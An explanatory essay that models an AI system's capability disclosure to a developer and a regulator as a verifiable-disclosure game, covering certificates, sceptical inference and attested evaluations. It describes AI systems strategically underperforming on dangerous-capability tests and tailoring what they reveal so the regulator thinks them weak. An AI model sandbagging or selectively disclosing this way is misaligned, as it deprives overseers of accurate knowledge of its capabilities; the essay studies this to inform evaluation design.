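# Partial Verifiable Disclosure by an AI System to a Developer and a Regulator

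## One AI system reporting to a developer and a regulator

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One of its topics is strategic disclosure, in which a party knows something others do not and chooses how much of it to reveal to people whose actions affect it. Disclosure is verifiable when the party can prove what it says, and partial when it can prove some of what it knows and withhold the rest. An AI system can be in this position with its developer and its regulator. Developers have to find out by testing which capabilities training has produced, and the test results depend partly on how the system chooses to perform.

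The system has opposite incentives when reporting to the developer and the regulator. Suppose it may or may not be able to find serious flaws in widely used software. The developer would sell the system only if it had this ability, and the regulator would restrict it only if it had this ability. A system that wants to be used widely and without restriction would therefore want the developer to believe it has the ability and the regulator to believe it doesn't. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes one view on which an AI's preferences are simply shorthand for coherent behaviour. The game below needs only this sense of "wants", which need not imply an inner life.

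Researchers have seen roughly this behaviour in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Bergemann and colleagues also point to work by van der Weij and colleagues on models that can underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. This is close to reporting strong results on the figures a developer advertises and weak results on the figures a regulator watches. These are laboratory findings, and they do not show how often systems in ordinary use do anything similar.

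A developer and a regulator can also disagree in practice about what a system can do. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, and the company disabled both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it judged the ability shown to be minor and widely available from other models. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after about two weeks and that Anthropic committed to giving federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release.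 The developer and the regulator, the two receivers in the game, each acted on their own view of the same system, although the dispute was not about what the models themselves chose to reveal.

### The players and their choices

The game has one sender, the AI system, and two receivers, the developer and the regulator. The system's type is its capability, which is either high (H) or low (L). Only the system knows its type, but all three players know one another's payoffs and the prior, which is the probability of H before any messages are sent. The system sends its messages, each receiver forms a belief about the type, and then the developer deploys the system or shelves it while the regulator restricts it or leaves it alone.

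If the type were known to be H, the right actions would be "deploy" for the developer and "restrict" for the regulator. If it were known to be L, they would be "shelve" and "leave alone".

This division of labour is cleaner than the real one. Bergemann and colleagues quote the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all require stronger safeguards before a more capable model is released, so a real developer shares some of the regulator's caution. The game gives the developer only the commercial decision and the regulator all the caution, which makes the conflict between the two audiences as sharp as it can be. The regulator's power is also idealised, at least in the United States. The June order rested on export controls, and CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that, as of late October, lawmakers had not moved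 forward with a Senate proposal that would let the government block the release of unsafe models.

### What the system gains and loses

The system's payoff depends on four numbers. The system receives v_H when the developer acts correctly towards a high type, v_L when the developer acts correctly towards a low type, and 0 when the developer errs. The payoffs from the regulator's actions are defined in the same way, with w_H and w_L, and the system's total payoff is the sum of the two parts. If a number is negative, the system prefers that receiver to err for that type.

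The zero is only a reference point, because only differences in payoff affect anyone's choice. With v_L = −1, for instance, a low-capability system is one unit worse off if the developer rightly shelves it than if the developer deploys it by mistake.

Two sets of numbers will serve as running examples:

- Case A: v_H = 3, v_L = −1, w_H = −1, w_L = 3.
- Case B: v_H = 1, v_L = −3, w_H = −3, w_L = 1.

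In both cases the system prefers deployment to shelving and freedom to restriction, whatever its type. The cases differ in which outcomes have the larger stakes. In Case A, a capable system gains 3 if the developer recognizes its capability, and a harmless system gains 3 if the regulator recognizes that it is harmless and leaves it unrestricted. The system loses only 1 if the developer finds it weak, and only 1 if the regulator finds it dangerous. In Case B, the system loses 3 from each of these unfavorable findings and gains only 1 from each favorable one.

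Adding the two parts gives the system's payoff for each pair of actions.

| True type | Developer | Regulator | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | deploys | leaves alone | 3 | 1 |
| H | deploys | restricts | 2 | −2 |
| H | shelves | leaves alone | 0 | 0 |
| H | shelves | restricts | −1 | −3 |
| L | deploys | leaves alone | 3 | 1 |
| L | shelves | leaves alone | 2 | −2 |
| L | deploys | restricts | 0 | 0 |
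| L | shelves | restricts | −1 | −3 |

Deployment without restriction is the best outcome for either type in either case, and shelving with restriction is the worst. The cases differ in whether the system prefers both receivers to be correct or both to be mistaken. When both are correct, it gets 2 in Case A and −2 in Case B. When both are mistaken, it gets 0 in either case.

Adding the parts of the system's payoff relies on the questionable assumption that the value of deployment to the system doesn't depend on what the regulator does. Each receiver's payoff is likewise assumed not to depend on the other's action. An outright ban would break this assumption, since deploying a model that no one may use is worth little to its developer or, on any natural reading, to the model. "Restrict" should therefore mean limiting who may use the system, or for what. For example, Bove reports that before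 the US government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 altogether, it let Anthropic release the model to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

### When each receiver changes its action

The receivers' payoffs are simpler, because a receiver always wants to be right. A correct action is worth 7 to the developer when capability is high and 3 when it is low, while the regulator's payoffs are 4 and 6. A wrong action is worth 0 to either. The developer therefore loses more by missing a good product than by releasing a poor one. The regulator loses somewhat more by imposing a needless restriction than by missing a danger, which is plausible for a public authority that has to justify its orders in court.

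Let p be the probability that a receiver assigns to H. Deploying gives the developer 7p on average, since it is right only when the type is H, and shelving gives it 3(1 − p). It deploys when

7p > 3(1 − p), that is, when p > 3/10.

The regulator restricts when

4p > 6(1 − p), that is, when p > 6/10.

The action thresholds are t_D = 0.3 for the developer and t_R = 0.6 for the regulator. Each receiver's threshold is the value of a correct action in L divided by the sum of the values of a correct action in L and in H, so it falls as the receiver cares more about getting H right. At the threshold, both actions are equally good.

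If the prior is 0.4 and there is no further information, the developer compares 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 with 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and deploys. The regulator compares 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 with 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and leaves the system alone. The developer acts as if capability were high and the regulator as if it were low, although both hold the same belief. This game descends from *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, in which Farrell and Gibbons (1989) call such a prior "incoherent" but add that nobody is being irrational. The receivers act differently because they care differently about the two kinds of mistake.

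Their own example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate would leave if they learned that the other will get it. But if neither knows, and each cares enough about not walking away from a promotion, both stay. A boss who wants to keep both therefore does best by revealing nothing about the choice.

The AI system is in the boss's position. If both receivers keep their prior beliefs, it is deployed without restriction, which is worth 3 to it in Case A and 1 in Case B, and no other outcome is better for either type. Learning the type would raise the developer's average payoff by 1.8, from 2.8 to 4.6, because the developer would shelve the weak systems it otherwise deploys. It would raise the regulator's by 1.6, from 3.6 to 5.2, because the regulator would restrict the capable systems it otherwise leaves unrestricted. Learning the type would lower the system's payoff by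 1 in Case A and by 3 in Case B.

Whether the system can keep its type private depends on what it can prove and on what the developer and regulator infer about it if it proves nothing.

### Equilibrium and full revelation

An equilibrium is a set of plans and beliefs under which no player could do better by changing its own plan while the others kept theirs. The system's plan specifies what each type will send, and each receiver's plan specifies how it will act after each message it might see. Each receiver's beliefs must fit the system's plan. For example, if only high types send a certain message, a receiver that sees it must conclude that the type is H. In the equilibria considered here, no player chooses at random.

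This rule doesn't determine what a receiver should believe after a message that the plan never calls for. The receiver must still believe something, and that belief determines whether the system has an incentive to send the message. A full description of an equilibrium therefore includes the receivers' beliefs after unexpected messages. With two receivers, it also matters whether both must reach the same conclusion from the same unexpected message.

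Full revelation is an equilibrium in which every receiver learns the type for certain. In a pooling equilibrium, the types all send the same message, so the receivers keep their prior beliefs.

Full revelation can fail when the system reports privately to the developer and cannot prove its type. Suppose it can say only "high" or "low", and the developer believes it. A low type is shelved if it tells the truth, but if it says "high" it is deployed and gains 1 in Case A or 3 in Case B. The low type therefore has a reason to lie, so truthful reporting and a trusting developer do not form an equilibrium.

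### Private and public channels

A channel is private when each receiver sees only what the system addresses to it, as in separate confidential briefings to the developer and the regulator. It is public when both receivers see the same message and each knows that the other sees it, as in a single report on the public record.

If the developer and the regulator draw the same belief from a public message, only three outcomes are possible. Below 0.3, the developer shelves and the regulator does not restrict. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the developer deploys and the regulator does not restrict. Above 0.6, the developer deploys and the regulator restricts. The developer cannot shelve while the regulator restricts, because that would require the shared belief to be both below 0.3 and above 0.6.

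Private channels remove that link because the developer and the regulator can then hold different beliefs. In public, the system gets its favourite outcome only if both receivers stay unsure, but in private it could also get it by convincing the developer of H and the regulator of L. The worst outcome also becomes possible, if the developer concludes L and the regulator H. Both receivers understand this, so a regulator that hears a reassuring account in private will discount it. In public, the system cannot tailor its message to each receiver, which makes some lies less attractive but also means that any truth it discloses reaches the receiver who will dislike it.

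### Origins of the model and the open questions

Farrell and Gibbons extended Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's theory, in which a sender makes statements to a single receiver, to cases with two receivers. Their examples include a firm that speaks to investors while a rival decides whether to enter its market, a firm that faces both bond-raters and a union, and a politician with liberal and conservative constituents. In their model, the sender could not prove any statement. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) also has one sender and two receivers but lets the sender certify statements. Koessler found that proof changes which channel can inform the receivers.

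Economists are still studying how public messages compare with private ones. *Going Public* (2026), on communication with a group that decides collectively, presents the comparison as a trade-off between flexibility and credibility. In its model, public messages can achieve everything that private ones can, but this result does not carry over to every game with several listeners.

The closest model built for AI is that of Bergemann and colleagues, in which a system can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. Their system faces a single designer, who commits in advance to a rule linking reports to permissions. In the present game, the system faces both a developer and a regulator, and neither commits to a rule. Each does what seems best given what it sees, so the system can influence them only through their beliefs.

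What can an AI system prove about its own capability, and is it easier to prove H or L? What should a receiver conclude when no proof arrives? When do two receivers learn the type from a public message but neither learns it from a private one, and when is the reverse true? Does it help to combine the channels, or to let one receiver pass a proof on to the other? Does a trained model behave enough like the Sender for any of this to apply to it? If the developer can choose the channel, which arrangement serves it best, given that the regulator may also learn whatever the developer learns?

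## What an AI system can and cannot prove about its capabilities

What the AI system can prove depends on which messages it can send. Let M(t) be the set of messages that a system of type t can send. A message in both M(H) and M(L) does not by itself rule out either type, since either could have sent it. A message in M(H) but not in M(L) rules out L. Such a message is a certificate of H, and the statement it carries is certifiable. *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) gives the general form: a message certifies the set of types that can send it. With three types, a message that only types 2 and 3 can send proves that the system is one of those two types, but not which.

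In the same notation, cheap talk consists of the messages that every type can send. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) illustrates the difference with money. Someone with ten dollars in their pocket can say they have twenty, but they cannot show twenty.

Any type can send a costly signal, as with cheap talk, but sending it costs some types more than others. Strausz formally treats a certificate as the extreme case, in which the cost is prohibitive for any type that lacks the evidence. The receiver decides what to examine in an audit, whereas the sender decides whether to show a certificate. In the present game, as in Forges and Koessler's, the sender can always stay silent. A capability test shares features of audits and certificates, because a regulator may set the test while the system still chooses how to perform on it.

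In one of Forges and Koessler's examples, certification can make both an expert and a decision-maker better off. The expert knows which of two equally likely states is true, and the decision-maker chooses among five actions. In each state, the expert wants the decision-maker to believe the other is true, so the expert's unverified claims convey no information, however long the two talk. The expert gets 0 and the decision-maker gets 7. If the expert can certify the state, full revelation becomes an equilibrium, in which the expert gets 2 in one state and 1 in the other, and the decision-maker gets 10.

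A sender cannot prove everything it knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Koessler 2007), a set of lecture slides, lists intentions, tastes and the quality of a project as things people usually cannot certify, and income, a car's maintenance history and a doctor's degree as things they sometimes can. An AI system's capability is like the degree when the system can show it on demand, but like the quality of a project when nobody has agreed on a test.

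### Four evidence structures

With two types there are four possibilities. In each, both types can stay silent or say "high" or "low" without proof.

| Evidence structure | What H can add | What L can add |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing provable | nothing | nothing |
| Both types provable | a certificate of H | a certificate of L |
| Only H provable | a certificate of H | nothing |
| Only L provable | nothing | a certificate of L |

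Farrell and Gibbons studied the case where nothing is provable, while much of the later theory assumes that every type can prove itself. When only H is provable, a weak system that truthfully says "low" cannot prove it. The receivers may still learn its type, depending on what they infer from the missing certificate.

### When a false report carries information

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) shows that when an agent can prove only some things about itself, the revelation principle can fail once there are three possible types, such as three degrees of capability. The principle is central to mechanism design, the study of rules that a principal commits to in advance and that link an agent's messages to decisions. Under this principle, whatever a principal can achieve with some rule, it can also achieve by asking the agent for its type, under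 a rule that makes the truth the agent's best answer. If an agent gains by lying under the old rule, a new rule can give it the same outcome for reporting honestly.

Green and Laffont's example has three types and two outcomes. In the version below, the types are levels of capability, the outcomes are narrow and wide access, and the payoffs come from Strausz's account. A system can overstate its level by one step but cannot understate it.

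| True level | Levels it can report | Payoff from narrow access | Payoff from wide access | What the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 10 | 15 | narrow |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 5 | 10 | wide |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 15 | wide |

Systems at every level prefer wide access. The principal can get the intended result by granting wide access only to systems that report level 3. A level 1 system cannot make that report, so it gets narrow access. A level 2 system falsely reports level 3 and gets wide access. A level 3 system truthfully reports level 3 and also gets wide access.

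No rule under which every level reports honestly can do this. For level 2 to report honestly and get wide access, a report of "2" must lead to wide access. But level 1 can also report "2", and would do so to get that access. Level 2's false report was useful because level 1 could not make the same report.

Green and Laffont identified when the principle holds. Their nested range condition requires that if type a can report type b, then a can also send every report that b can send. The example violates this condition, since level 1 can report 2 and level 2 can report 3, but level 1 cannot report 3. Koessler's slides give a short proof that the condition is sufficient. Suppose that some rule produces the intended outcomes but no truthful rule does. Then some type a can report another type b and prefers b's outcome to its own. Under the original rule, b gets that outcome by sending some message.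 If a could send the same message, it would, and the original rule would not produce the intended outcomes. So b can send a message that a cannot, which violates the condition because a can report b.

The condition holds when a system can understate its level to any degree but never overstate it. It also holds in every two-type game, because a type that can report the other can already send both reports. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest in *Implementation with partial verification* that the condition may be too restrictive for economic settings. When it doesn't hold, the revelation principle can fail. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that finding the best rule without that principle is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even with two outcomes and types that all have the same preferences.

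The developer and the regulator do not commit to a rule, so the revelation principle does not apply directly to their game. One lesson still applies, which is that a message can prove something even when its literal content is false, because what it proves depends on which types could have sent it. If a level 2 system reports "3", the report is false, but it proves that the level is not 1 because a level 1 system could not have sent it.

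### Combining certificates

Green and Laffont allow one report per agent. *Communication equilibria with partially verifiable types* (Forges and Koessler, 2005) recovers a form of the revelation principle by letting the sender combine reports. In the example, the report "1" proves level 1, the report "2" proves level 1 or 2, and the report "3" proves level 2 or 3. A level 2 system that sends both "2" and "3" therefore proves that its level is exactly 2. A level 3 system can prove only that its level is 2 or 3.

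The principal can now ask each system for its level and its strongest proof, and grant wide access whenever the proof excludes level 1. A level 1 system has no such proof, and a level 2 system could still pass for level 3 but would gain nothing by it, so truthful reporting is again a best choice for every system. Forges and Koessler show in general that a claim plus the strongest available proof can achieve anything a longer exchange could, including one with several rounds or random steps.

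Strausz achieves a similar result with a single piece of evidence. The rule specifies which evidence must accompany each claim, so a system that claims to be at level 2 must back this with the report "3", which a level 1 system cannot produce. Strausz acknowledges the objection that such rules in effect force the agent to present its evidence, which may be too coercive in some settings. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a revelation principle for AI agents that report repeatedly and whose possible reports depend on their type.

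More certificates can also make it harder for a principal to get the outcomes it wants. In another of Strausz's examples, the principal wants to give each type the outcome it likes less. Two types with opposite tastes can both send the same report, so whichever outcome follows it, one of them will send it to get the outcome it prefers. The principal succeeds only by refusing to accept that report.

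### Who gains when more is provable

In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) asks who benefits when a sender's claims become more verifiable. The sender and a receiver both start with a probability of 1/4 that the state is good. The sender secretly chooses a test of the state, sees the result, and then sends a message or stays silent. Its payoff depends only on the receiver's final belief that the state is good: 0 below 0.4, 1 from 0.4 up to 0.8, and 3 at 0.8 or above.

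If the receiver could see which test the sender chose, the sender would pick one that moves the receiver's belief to either 0 or 0.8. The belief must average 0.25, so the result that raises it to 0.8 would occur with probability 0.25/0.8, and the sender's expected payoff would be about 0.94.

If the choice of test is secret and the only certificate proves that the sender's own belief is at least 0.5, the receiver can no longer trust the certificate to mean 0.8, because the sender could switch to a weaker test that yields the certificate more often. In equilibrium, the sender uses a test that leads to a belief of 0 or 0.5, the lowest belief that qualifies for the certificate, and its expected payoff is 0.5. If a second certificate can prove a belief of at least 0.9, the sender switches to a test that leads to 0 or 0.9, and its expected payoff rises to 3 × 0.25/0.9, or about 0.83.

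The stronger certificate helps the sender by removing a temptation that the receiver would otherwise take into account. Escudé compares this to giving the sender more power to commit. The gain is certain only if the sender can already prove something that leaves it better off than the receiver's initial belief would. Otherwise, more verifiability can hurt the sender, because a receiver who knows that good news can be proved starts to doubt the sender's claims of ignorance.

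Escudé's receiver does best when the sender can prove only certainty that the state is good. The sender then tests fully and reveals the result, for an expected payoff of 0.75 in the example. This resembles the structure in which only H is provable, but the comparison with the AI system is loose. Escudé's sender must find out the state, while the AI system starts out knowing its type. Escudé's sender also always gains from a higher belief that the state is good, whereas the AI system wants the developer to believe H and the regulator to believe L.

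A receiver can also lose from richer evidence. In an example from Koessler's slides with three equally likely types, the receiver's average payoff is 10/3 in one cheap-talk equilibrium but only 8/3 when every type can certify itself. In the cheap-talk equilibrium, types 1 and 2 send the same message, and one action works fairly well for the receiver with both. When types can certify themselves, type 1 does better by proving its type. Type 2 then prefers to be grouped with type 3, and the receiver has no good action for that pair.

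### Proving ability and proving inability

Of the four structures, the one in which only H is provable fits an AI system most closely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. Success shows that the system had the ability and tried, while failure shows only that it lacked the ability or did not try. A system proves H if it finds serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software under conditions that exclude luck and outside help. If it finds none, it has not proved L, because it may have underperformed on purpose.

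In the notation above, success is only in M(H), while failure is in both M(H) and M(L). A failed test is therefore cheap talk, no matter how carefully the examiners ran it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues formally that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but cannot establish a maximum unless the model cooperates. If a model cannot tell two inputs apart, it must answer both in the same way, so an examiner who can tell them apart and tries both will see the shortfall. A model that can tell them apart can answer them differently or alike. The result concerns distinguishing inputs, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. A system that merely copies its input passes Mahran's basic test without being competent at anything else.

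An AI system cannot prove an upper limit on its capabilities by combining certificates. Each successful demonstration sets only a lower limit, and several together prove only the highest of those limits. In Green and Laffont's example, by contrast, an agent at level 2 could prove its exact level because it could make a report that an agent at level 3 could not, and that report set an upper limit.

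Developers still argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of a dangerous action. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), such an argument has to show that the model could not carry out the action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. The tests have to resemble real use, which for manipulation means using human participants. Evaluators also need strong elicitation, meaning prompts, extra training and other techniques that draw out as much of the ability as possible. The argument also assumes that the model is doing its best on the tests.

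The running example shows how much rests on that last assumption. Start from the prior of 0.4. Suppose that a capable system doing its best fails the test one time in five, and that a weak system always fails. After a failure, the probability of H is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.12.

That is below the developer's threshold of 0.3, so the developer shelves the system. If a capable system fails as often as a weak one, the probability stays at 0.4 and neither the developer nor the regulator changes its action. The strength of a failed test as evidence therefore depends on how often a capable system would fail it.

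Evidence other than behaviour also has limits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that claims about a model's capabilities are hard to verify precisely from facts about its training. Mahran also finds that a probe of a model's internal states cannot prove that something is absent if the probe treats different states as the same. These limits still allow good evidence of L, but not a certificate of it.

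A certificate of H can depend on how the evaluator defines capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference that presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable, and show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. Finding a new software flaw leaves little room for such disputes, but a score of 74 on a general test proves H only to a receiver who accepts the test as a measure of capability.

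When the system can prove only H, it can prove to the developer what would get it deployed, but it cannot prove to the regulator what would keep it unrestricted.

### Signed logs and attested tests

When a developer reports that its model passed a test, the result is convincing only if a regulator can trust that this model took the test, that nobody changed the score, and that the report includes the unfavourable runs. Engineers have built technical certificates for each of these points.

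Signed logs guard against altered or invented results. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which an AI agent attaches records to its claims. A service outside the agent's control signs these records, which come from a log the agent cannot write to. A cryptographic proof, built from a short chain of hashes, shows that each record is in the log. The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's word is never marked as proven, which matches the distinction between cheap talk and certificates.

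Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. Receivers using it accepted 10 of the lies, while receivers using Google's Agent2Agent protocol without such evidence accepted all 712. Each of the 10 relied on stale evidence, such as a record that a software test had passed, when the code had since changed and the test now failed. Such a log proves that something happened, but not that a state still holds. It also does not prove that something never happened, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. The proof also depends on the honesty of the service that signs the records.

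Attestation identifies the software that ran, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how. A processor runs software in an isolated area that even the machine's operating system cannot read, and computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the code and settings loaded there. It then signs a report containing the hash and a challenge chosen by whoever requests the proof. The signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, and the challenge prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this method to safety benchmarks. The auditor and the developer load the test and the model into protected hardware, which runs the benchmark without revealing the model's weights or the test data, and the attested result goes into a public registry.

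Omitted runs are harder to detect. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes between having enough surviving records to recompute a reported result and having records of every planned run. The latter can be checked only if the evaluator commits to the full list of runs beforehand. In a trial with 30 runs listed in advance, the checking program reported complete coverage when all the records were present and returned "inconclusive" when the researchers withheld one. Such a list can reveal a missing record, but not a run that someone kept out of the system from the start. In the prototype, one operator also controlled all the supposedly separate roles.

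These certificates can serve either channel. Attestable Audits publishes its results, so its certificates are public. Zhu and Chang encrypt the private evidence so that only an auditor with the right key can open it, which lets a developer prove something to one party. Ghosh's messages name their recipient, but the protocol leaves secrecy to the connection. In any of these systems, the recipient may be able to pass on what it has received.

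An AI system can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but an attested failure does not prove that it lacks one. The attestation proves only that a particular model failed a particular test on particular hardware, and a capable model can fail the same test.

### Tools, prompts and dangerous demonstrations

Some capabilities appear only when a user writes a better prompt or connects the model to the right tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited is a claim about a test configuration. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain tasks.

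The type therefore needs a more exact definition than "the system can find serious flaws". Mahran distinguishes two ways to define the system. It can be the bare model, in which case prompts and tool outputs are inputs, or the deployed product with its instructions and tools, in which case changing a tool creates a different system. A developer selling a fixed product may care only about the product, while a regulator may care about what any user could get the model to do.

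Both receivers in the game face the same question, so the game needs a single definition. Let H mean that some set of prompts and tools within users' reach brings out the ability. One success with any such set then proves H. L is even harder to prove than before because it now covers every set, including those that nobody has tried. The narrower definition, tied to one product, reduces the number of setups to test, but the tests still rely on the model doing its best. H can be proved under either definition, and L cannot. Under the wider definition, however, a new tool can turn L into H without any change to the model, so a record of failed tests may become outdated. A demonstration of H for a given model stays valid while the tools it used remain available.

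Some demonstrations of capability are dangerous to publish. For example, a working attack on widely used software is an excellent certificate of H, but publishing it would give the attack to every reader. If the system can show the attack only in a confidential briefing, M(H) is larger in private than in public, so the evidence structure depends on the channel.

Publishing the result without the demonstration could close that gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes devices that would guarantee to the developer and the evaluator that neither learns anything from the other except the final result. The evaluator would not see the model's weights, and the developer could not train the model to do badly on the test questions because it would not see them. Researchers have built a prototype with existing hardware. However, outsiders cannot judge whether the hidden test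 measures the ability in question, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. In the game, the system can send the same certificates privately and publicly. For a dangerous ability, this is realistic only if the public channel can carry an attested result that both receivers accept in place of the attack itself.

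## What silence reveals to a single receiver

A developer or regulator that receives no certificate still has to act, so it must infer something from the missing proof. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that the receiver should assume the worst, and that a sender who expects this will prove what it knows. Their argument assumes that the sender faces one receiver and can prove its type for free. Economists call it unraveling, because the best type has reason to disclose, then the next best, and so on until only the worst type gains nothing from disclosing.

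### Unraveling step by step

Suppose an AI system has one of five equally likely capability levels and can prove which one. The developer chooses how widely to release the system, on a scale from 1 to 5, and matches the release to the level it expects the system to have. The system wants the widest release it can get, whatever its level.

If systems at every level stayed silent, the developer would expect level 3 on average and choose a release of 3. A level 5 system could then prove its level and get a release of 5 instead. Once level 5 systems do this, silence can come only from levels 1 to 4, which average 2.5, so level 4 systems gain by proving their level too. The average for silent systems then falls to 2, so level 3 systems prove their level, and then to 1.5, so level 2 systems do the same. Only level 1 systems remain silent, so the developer can infer their level from their silence.

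The steps above show that no equilibrium can leave two levels mixed together, since a sender at the higher level would prove it. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, separately shows that a fully revealing equilibrium exists. In its proof, the receiver responds to any message by believing the worst possibility for the sender that the message still allows. The sender can then do no better than prove everything, and the receiver's beliefs are correct.

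This rule is called sceptical inference. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) illustrates it with the claim that a student is in the top ten. A sceptical listener concludes that the student came tenth, because anyone speaking for a student who came ninth would have said "top nine".

*Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) shows that when every type of sender wants to look as high as possible, each needs to prove only a lower limit equal to its true level. A level 4 system that proves "at least 4" gets a release of 4, and no weaker system can send the same message. An AI system's demonstrations can prove only lower limits, but these are enough when the system wants to impress the developer. To look weak to the regulator, it would have to prove upper limits, such as "at most 2".

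According to *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023), unraveling also requires that everyone know the sender is informed, that disclosure be costless, and that the information be verifiable. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) adds that the receiver must be able to adjust its action to small changes in its belief, which a developer that can only deploy or shelve cannot do.

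### When the worst belief depends on the type

Sceptical inference is simple when every type wants to look capable, but some senders want to look better than they are when they are weak and worse when they are strong. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extended Milgrom's result to senders whose preferred action by the receiver varies with their type.

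Mathis gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorise. Both want more surgery the worse the patient's condition is. But a fairly healthy patient wants more surgery than the doctor wants to perform, and a very sick one wants less. If the doctor offers no proof of the diagnosis, the patient should assume the condition at which they would agree. The doctor of a healthy patient would then have to do even more surgery than after an honest diagnosis, and the doctor of a very sick patient would be allowed to do even less. Both doctors therefore prefer to prove the diagnosis.

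The patient's assumption is a worst-case inference, meaning that every type able to send the message would be at least as well off if the receiver knew its true type instead. If every type can prove what it is, full revelation is an equilibrium exactly when each possible message has such an inference. For senders that can prove only part of what they know, Mathis also requires each type to have a message of its own that no other type both can send and would want to send.

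A worst-case inference can exist even when each type would like to pass for the other, as in the five-action example from Forges and Koessler. Koessler's slides show why certification works there. A decision-maker who sees no proof treats the two states as equally likely and takes a middle action, which the expert likes less than the right action in either state. The developer in the present game has no middle action, so its interpretation of silence must lead to either deployment or shelving.

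### When the developer can learn the type

Mathis's theorem assumes a continuous range of actions, but the same reasoning gives the conditions directly when there are two types and two actions. The system gets v_H or v_L when the developer acts correctly towards a high or low type, and 0 when the developer errs.

If nothing is provable, each type can send whatever the other sends. A low type gets v_L if it says "low" and 0 if it says "high", so it tells the truth only if v_L ≥ 0. For the same reason, a high type tells the truth only if v_H ≥ 0. Both types therefore tell the truth only if the system never gains by misleading the developer.

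If both types can prove what they are, the developer can ignore unproven claims and only needs to interpret silence in a way that gives neither type a reason to withhold proof. Suppose it interprets silence as L and shelves the system. A low type then gets v_L with or without proof, while a high type gets v_H with proof and 0 without it, so neither gains by withholding proof if v_H ≥ 0. If the developer interprets silence as H and deploys, the condition is v_L ≥ 0. Only one of these conditions has to hold. If v_H and v_L are both negative, the high type gains from silence under the first interpretation and the low type gains under the second.

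If only H is provable, a low type can send only unproven messages. For full revelation, the developer must read the message that low types send as L. A high type could send it too and get 0, so full revelation requires v_H ≥ 0. v_L no longer matters, because a low type cannot produce a certificate of H. If only L is provable, the condition is v_L ≥ 0.

The regulator's conditions have the same form, with w_H and w_L.

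| Evidence structure | Developer can learn the type if | In Cases A and B | Regulator can learn the type if | In Cases A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing provable | v_H ≥ 0 and v_L ≥ 0 | no | w_H ≥ 0 and w_L ≥ 0 | no |
| Both types provable | v_H ≥ 0 or v_L ≥ 0 | yes | w_H ≥ 0 or w_L ≥ 0 | yes |
| Only H provable | v_H ≥ 0 | yes | w_H ≥ 0 | no |
| Only L provable | v_L ≥ 0 | no | w_L ≥ 0 | yes |

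Cases A and B give the same answers because only the signs of v_H, v_L, w_H and w_L matter here. In both cases, v_H and w_L are positive, while v_L and w_H are negative. Their sizes matter when one public message reaches both receivers, who must then draw the same conclusion from an unexpected silence. Koessler calls this requirement the common belief condition.

The case where only H is provable is the closest to a real AI system. In this case, a private channel can inform the developer but not the regulator, because a capable system wants only the developer to know its ability.

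More suspicion would not help the regulator, because sceptical inference leads to disclosure only when the types it harms can prove it wrong. At a prior of 0.4, both types stay silent and the regulator restricts neither. It cannot infer H from silence, because in equilibrium its beliefs must match what the types do, and every weak system is silent. If the prior were 0.7, the regulator would restrict every silent system, including the harmless ones by mistake, and capable systems would still gain nothing by disclosing.

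### Full revelation is possible but not guaranteed

Under the conditions in the table, a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but other equilibria may also exist. At a prior of 0.4, there is always an equilibrium in which the system proves nothing to either receiver, whatever it can prove.

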